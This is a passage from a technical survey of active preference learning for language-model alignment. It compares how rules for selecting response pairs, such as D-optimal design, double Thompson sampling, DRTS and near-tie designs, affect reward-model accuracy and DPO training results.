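A second algorithm reduces the burden on the person. It keeps $s=1$ but collects a batch of trajectory pairs before asking anything, and it selects pairs from the batch by D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments. At each step it adds the pair that most increases the determinant of $V$. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories, then

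$$\det(V+\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top})=\det(V)\,\big(1+\mathbf{z}^{\top}V^{-1}\mathbf{z}\big)$$

so the best pair is the one with the largest $\mathbf{z}^{\top}V^{-1}\mathbf{z}$. The experimental version of APO uses the same criterion, but here it applies only to behaviour that Thompson sampling has proposed. This comes close to the first step of IDRL.

Selection stops once the chosen pairs provide as much information, measured by the determinant, as asking about every pair once. The bound on cumulative regret rises only by a constant factor, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In the worst case, any algorithm that keeps regret to order $\sqrt T$ must ask a number of questions proportional to $T$, so any larger reduction in questions depends on the task.

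The experiments tested the algorithms on balancing a simulated pole on a cart, with simulated preferences and 10 runs. All versions did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version with D-optimal design scored highest and needed far fewer comparisons. The experiments covered only the cumulative-regret setting, and none involved a language model.

### How the algorithms compare with IDRL

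| Algorithm | What it selects | Counterpart of IDRL's candidate policies | Planner needed to choose a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Prompt and one response | Responses whose upper limit is high enough to win | No |
| Das and colleagues | Prompt and both responses | None; any two responses can qualify | No |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Both responses | Winners under two sampled reward functions | No |
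| Cercola and colleagues | Both responses | A sampled winner and a scored rival | No |
| Qi and colleagues | One response | None; it searches all policies | Yes, every round |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Both trajectories; the second algorithm also selects which pairs to ask about | Policies trained on sampled rewards (only with $s=1$) | Yes, every round |

The algorithms in the first four rows avoid planning because they choose from a list of responses. Developers still have to train the language model on the finished reward model, unless they generate many responses for each prompt and pick the best, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' proofs allow for an imperfect planner, but its policies' returns must be within a small, shrinking distance of the best return, which nobody can guarantee for the reinforcement learning used on large models.

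The guarantees are also weak at realistic sizes. According to Liu and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 model represents a prompt and response with 768 features, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model uses 4,096. Ignoring $\kappa$, constants and logarithms, a limit of order $d/\sqrt T$ falls to 1 after $d^2$ comparisons, which is about 590,000 for the small GPT-2 and 17 million for LLaMA. If it took $d^3$ comparisons instead, the figure for LLaMA would be 69 billion. Even then, a gap of 1 means people might prefer the best response 73% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that, in practice, RLHF greatly improves a model after only tens of thousands of interactions. The limits describe the worst case, so they show how the required number of comparisons grows but do not predict how many a developer will need.

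Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticize the suboptimality gap. It depends on a single worst prompt, so it is a poor measure of how hard a particular problem is. It is also zero for a reward model that identifies the best response but ranks the second and third in the wrong order, which could mislead later training. They propose asking about near-ties instead. The second objection doesn't apply to a system that only has to pick the best response, since a decision-aware rule is designed to avoid ranking the others. But reinforcement learning on a language model uses the rewards of many mediocre responses on the way to a good one, so the order of the weaker responses may matter there.

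A language model may also explore enough without any special rule. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that always follows its current best estimate has cumulative regret that never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. This is partly due to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If rewards are bounded, the penalty keeps the probability of every response above a fixed fraction of its original value, so the system never entirely stops trying any of them. But that fraction shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows or the penalty weakens, and a response that the starting model almost never produces will remain rare.

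## What happens when language models are trained on the selected comparisons

The guarantees in the last section apply to systems that estimate a reward function from people's answers and then use it to pick responses. Many developers skip the reward function and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The person's answer still gives information about what people want, but the two responses also become training examples, and a pair that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

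### Training without a reward model

A widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has the same goal as RLHF, a high reward minus $\tau$ times the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy that best meets this goal multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results. Read backwards, this means that any policy $\pi$ implies a reward function:

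$$r(x,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the language model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the person chose $a^+$ and rejected $a^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right]$$

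Each training step pushes the two responses apart with a weight of $1/(1+e^{z})$. At the start $z$ is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this is true however much better one response is than the other. The weight falls to 0.1 when $z$ reaches 2.2.

### Thirty models and one judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses to compare. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models wrote one response each. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

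A reward model then predicted the reward of every response. It consisted of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. The average of their predictions was the estimate, and the spread set its upper and lower limits. The selection rule picked two responses to each prompt, and a judge decided which was better. After every batch of 64 prompts, the reward model trained on the judge's decisions so far.

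The judge was also a language model, Qwen 3 235B. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the response with the higher average won.

At the end, Melikidze and colleagues set aside the 20 networks and used only the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They tested the language model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of human preference. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2.

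Three of the rules came from research on dueling bandits. Two of them, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, are decision-aware. Double Thompson sampling pairs two responses that might each be the best. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival and pairs it with the rival it is least sure to beat. The third, InfoMax, is a parameter-entropy rule that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

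Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for finding pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a reward for each response between its lower and upper limits and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the upper limit of one response and the lower limit of the other.

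Suppose response A's reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5, B's between 1 and 3, and C's between −2 and 0. Only A or B can be the best. All three bandit rules compare A with B. DRTS compares C with one of the others, and DeltaUCB compares B with C. In either case C will almost certainly lose, and the result does little to settle whether A or B is better.

The table lists eight of the nine methods in order of the average gap between the judge's scores for the two responses. The last two columns give the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

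| Rule | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Language model, mean gain | Reward model, gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen (always pairs the same small and large model) | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
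| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin (judge scores all 30 responses first) | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB gained more than twice as much as random choice, while both decision-aware rules did worse than random choice. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, but the order stays the same without it, with mean gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling. The pattern also held on three other collections of prompts. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs from random choice or the bandit rules.

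The lead in reward modelling is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues reran their own two selection rules with five random seeds, the language model's mean gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still far above random choice. But the reward model's mean gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random pairs and slightly below the single result for InfoMax. The figures in the table may be somewhat high because they chose the settings that scored best on these benchmarks.

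### Why two strong answers teach little

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the rejected response. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find excellent responses and then compare them with each other, so DPO raises the probability of one good answer and lowers that of another. In the table, the language model's gain rises as the gap widens to about 1.6 points, then levels off.

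Wrong labels may be part of the problem. The judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, and errors are more likely when two answers are almost equally good. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues that near-ties add noise and pull the model in conflicting directions.

But poorly chosen pairs can harm training even when every label is right. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code and solve mathematics problems. For the coding problems, every chosen answer had passed its tests and every rejected answer had failed at least one. Rejected answers from a smaller model gave better results than rejected answers from the model being trained. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the researchers replaced its rejected answers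 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a near miss shares too much with the correct answer. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the part that matters. A program that returns the largest number but never a number below zero is mostly right, so training against it also discourages what it gets right. Rejected programs still worked better than gibberish after the researchers moved them to other prompts and scrambled them, so part of their value didn't depend on the question.

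Near-ties may still be useful with a different training method. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided existing comparisons into three groups by the gap in ratings and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each. With DPO, results got worse as the gap shrank. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a close pair, which is a known problem. When the researchers used DPO only for the clearer pairs and trained the model to imitate the chosen response in the others, the model did better than with DPO alone. This shows that the responses in the close pairs were useful, but it doesn't show that the comparisons were, because imitating either of two almost equally good responses might help.

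The results for DeltaQwen suggest that the judge's answers contributed little to the gains from DPO. This method, from earlier work by Geng and colleagues, always pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest mean gain in the language model test without using the judge. A pair with a large gap in quality therefore makes a good training example even without a judgment of which response is better. The reward model learned much less from these pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the pairs' lack of variety.

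### How far this counts against decision-aware rules

Double Thompson sampling did well at finding good responses, the task it was designed for. The responses it chose scored 4.86 on average, compared with 4.93 for the best of all 30. It used one comparison per prompt, whereas finding the best for certain required the judge to score all 30. That might satisfy a developer who wanted good responses to show to users or for a model to imitate.

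The mismatch arises because DPO does not use everything the system has learned. IDRL's planner can apply the learned reward function to behaviour that nobody has compared, but in *ActiveUltraFeedback* the reward model used to choose the questions was not used in the final training. None of the rules estimated which pair would most improve the language model, although the choice of pair should have depended on this.

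The experiment also does not favour reducing uncertainty about the reward as a whole. InfoMax did no better than the decision-aware rules when the selected pairs were used directly for DPO training, but it produced a better reward model than either of them, as information gain often did in the robot experiments.

The training algorithm also matters. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with two alternatives to DPO. IPO maximizes how often the model's responses beat those of a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts for response length.

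| Rule | Mean gain, DPO | Mean gain, IPO | Mean gain, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

With IPO, double Thompson sampling did about as well as random choice and DeltaUCB, but only with a large dataset. With SimPO, its gain came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, while its scores for mathematics and following instructions fell. MaxMinLCB's gain stayed close to zero with both algorithms, even though the responses it picked were nearly the same quality as those picked by double Thompson sampling. The average gap therefore can't fully explain these results, and the variety of the pairs may matter too.

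Other values of $\tau$ might also have changed the ranking under DPO. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) cites earlier evidence that pairs with a large gap work best with a high $\tau$ and close pairs with a low one. Melikidze and colleagues chose one $\tau$ using the original UltraFeedback pairs and used it for every rule.

DRTS looks for bad responses, so it also benefits from a fixed pool with many weak models. When the researchers restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, the mean gain for DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With five large and five small models, the gain was 0.090. A developer who generates all responses with one strong model may have few bad responses for DRTS to find.

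### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun recommend nearly the opposite of DRTS. In their setting, each prompt comes with two fixed responses, and the system chooses which pairs a person should label. They aim for a reward model that predicts the better response in every pair, and prefer this to aiming for a small suboptimality gap, which ignores the order of the losing responses. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* results give their objection some support, since reward models trained on pairs from double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were less accurate than those trained on random pairs.

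Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the difference between the features of two responses and $\theta$ the true reward weights, so that $\mathbf{z}^{\top}\theta$ is the gap in reward. The design gives each pair a share $\lambda$ of the questions, chosen to solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{\mathbf{z}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}\mathbf{z}}}{|\mathbf{z}^{\top}\theta|}$$

The numerator measures uncertainty about the gap, which APO is also designed to reduce. Dividing by the size of the gap is new. An uncertainty of 0.5 hardly matters if the estimated gap is 3, but if it is 0.1, either response could be better.

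The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Ask a set of warm-up questions and estimate the reward weights.
2. Calculate the best shares for the pairs that are still undecided, and ask questions accordingly.
3. Estimate the weights again and drop every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. Halve the threshold and return to step 2 until no pairs remain.
4. Ask the whole series of questions again, and fit the final reward model to the new answers.

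The last step is there because the proof requires that the choice of questions not depend on the answers used for the final estimate.

Zhao and Jun prove that the final model orders every pair correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The leading term in the number of questions is proportional to

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{\mathbf{z}}\frac{\mathbf{z}^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}\mathbf{z}}{(\mathbf{z}^{\top}\theta)^2}$$

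so halving all the gaps roughly quadruples it when the gaps are small. They also prove a lower limit for any method that gives the same guarantee. Leaving out logarithms and constants, $\rho^*$ exceeds that limit by at most a factor of about 19 if no gap is larger than 5, and about 2,750 if gaps can be as large as 10. Earlier guarantees depended only on the number of features and not on how hard the particular comparisons were.

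They also propose a simpler rule, which picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{uncertainty about the gap}\;-\;|\text{estimated gap}|$$

Like Zhao and Jun's rule, DeltaUCB favours uncertain pairs, but it adds the estimated gap to the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 and an uncertainty of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Zhao and Jun's rule scores them −1 and 0.3 and picks the second pair. With the same figures, DeltaUCB would score them 5 and 0.7 and pick the first.

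Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with $d$ pairs that each depend on a separate feature. One pair has a small gap $\epsilon$, and the rest have a gap of 1. APO divides its questions almost equally among the pairs and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ questions. The simpler rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$, because it stops asking about a pair once the order is clear. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, APO needs about 10,000 questions and the simpler rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

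About half of those 200 questions are about the one pair for which a mistake would lower the reward by only 0.1. If the gap were 0.01, that pair alone would need about 10,000 questions, and people would choose the better response only 50.25% of the time. Counting every wrongly ordered pair equally ignores how much reward each mistake loses, which was one of Lindner and colleagues' reasons for rejecting a rule based only on the identity of the best policy.

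### Tests on human labels

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They took the features from a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters and learned only the reward weights, from batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out judgements more accurately than APO, random choice and three other methods.

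They then used the learned reward function to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, rated the new rule's picks above those of every other method at all three labelling budgets, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. This test is closer to a decision about behaviour than a measure of accuracy is, but they did not train a language model on the comparisons or include a decision-aware rule such as double Thompson sampling.

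Only one test uses the full design, on artificial data with 60 pairs that have a large gap and 40 that have a small one. The full design settled the order of more pairs than any other method. A rule that always asked about the closest pair did much worse than the rest, because the close pairs all depended on similar features and their answers revealed little about the other pairs. So even for learning a reward function, a pair isn't worth asking about just because it is close.

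### Asking about one pair and training on another

Part of the disagreement arises because the two methods use pairs for different purposes. Zhao and Jun's system selects which existing pairs to label and uses the answers to fit a reward function. DRTS chooses which responses to pair, and every prompt gets a label. A near-tie can help a reward model learn where the boundary between better and worse lies, while a pair with a large gap gives DPO a clear direction for its update.

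This can't be the whole explanation. On RewardBench 2, reward models trained on pairs with a large gap did about as well as those trained on random pairs, or better, except when the pairs came from DeltaQwen. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also argues that larger gaps make a reward function easier to learn. The two experiments used different features, responses and tests, so neither shows which rule would do better under the other's conditions.

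A system can also train on a pair it didn't ask about. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* with a 9-billion-parameter model that kept learning as answers arrived. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, and the system asked about the two whose comparison had the most uncertain outcome. The answers updated a reward model. The language model then trained on the pair the system had asked about and on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated reward, which required no further answers.

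With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Its rule for choosing questions is much like InfoMax, which did poorly when the pairs it selected were used directly for DPO training. This fits the idea that uncertain pairs are useful for learning a reward function but need not be good training examples. However, part of the improvement came from learning continuously, since a version that chose questions at random also did much better than standard RLHF. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated all the answers, and the experiment did not include a decision-aware rule.

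Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also trained models continuously, but used DPO without a separate reward model. Their rule selected the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. (An earlier method by Muldrew and colleagues, also called active preference learning, instead selects the pairs with the least certain preference, according to *CoAct* (2026).) In tests with four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, one model beat its starting version 66% of the time after training with the rule and 85% after training on random pairs. Each round also took 20 times as long with the rule.

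With weak judges, random selection sometimes caused the smaller models to lose much of their general ability, and the rule did usually prevent this. But searching for a large gap is not enough to reproduce the success of DRTS. All the responses came from the model in training, so there may have been few large differences in quality to find. The implied reward is also a poor guide early on, because it is zero for every response until training changes the model.

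A brief search found no other 2026 comparison of these rules that used human labels, and Zhao and Jun's labels came from an existing dataset. A useful experiment would collect people's answers to the questions each rule selects, then train the same language model on those answers both directly with DPO and through a reward model that chooses its own training pairs. If double Thompson sampling failed only with DPO, the problem would be the use of its questions as training examples, whereas failure with both methods would mean the questions themselves were the problem.
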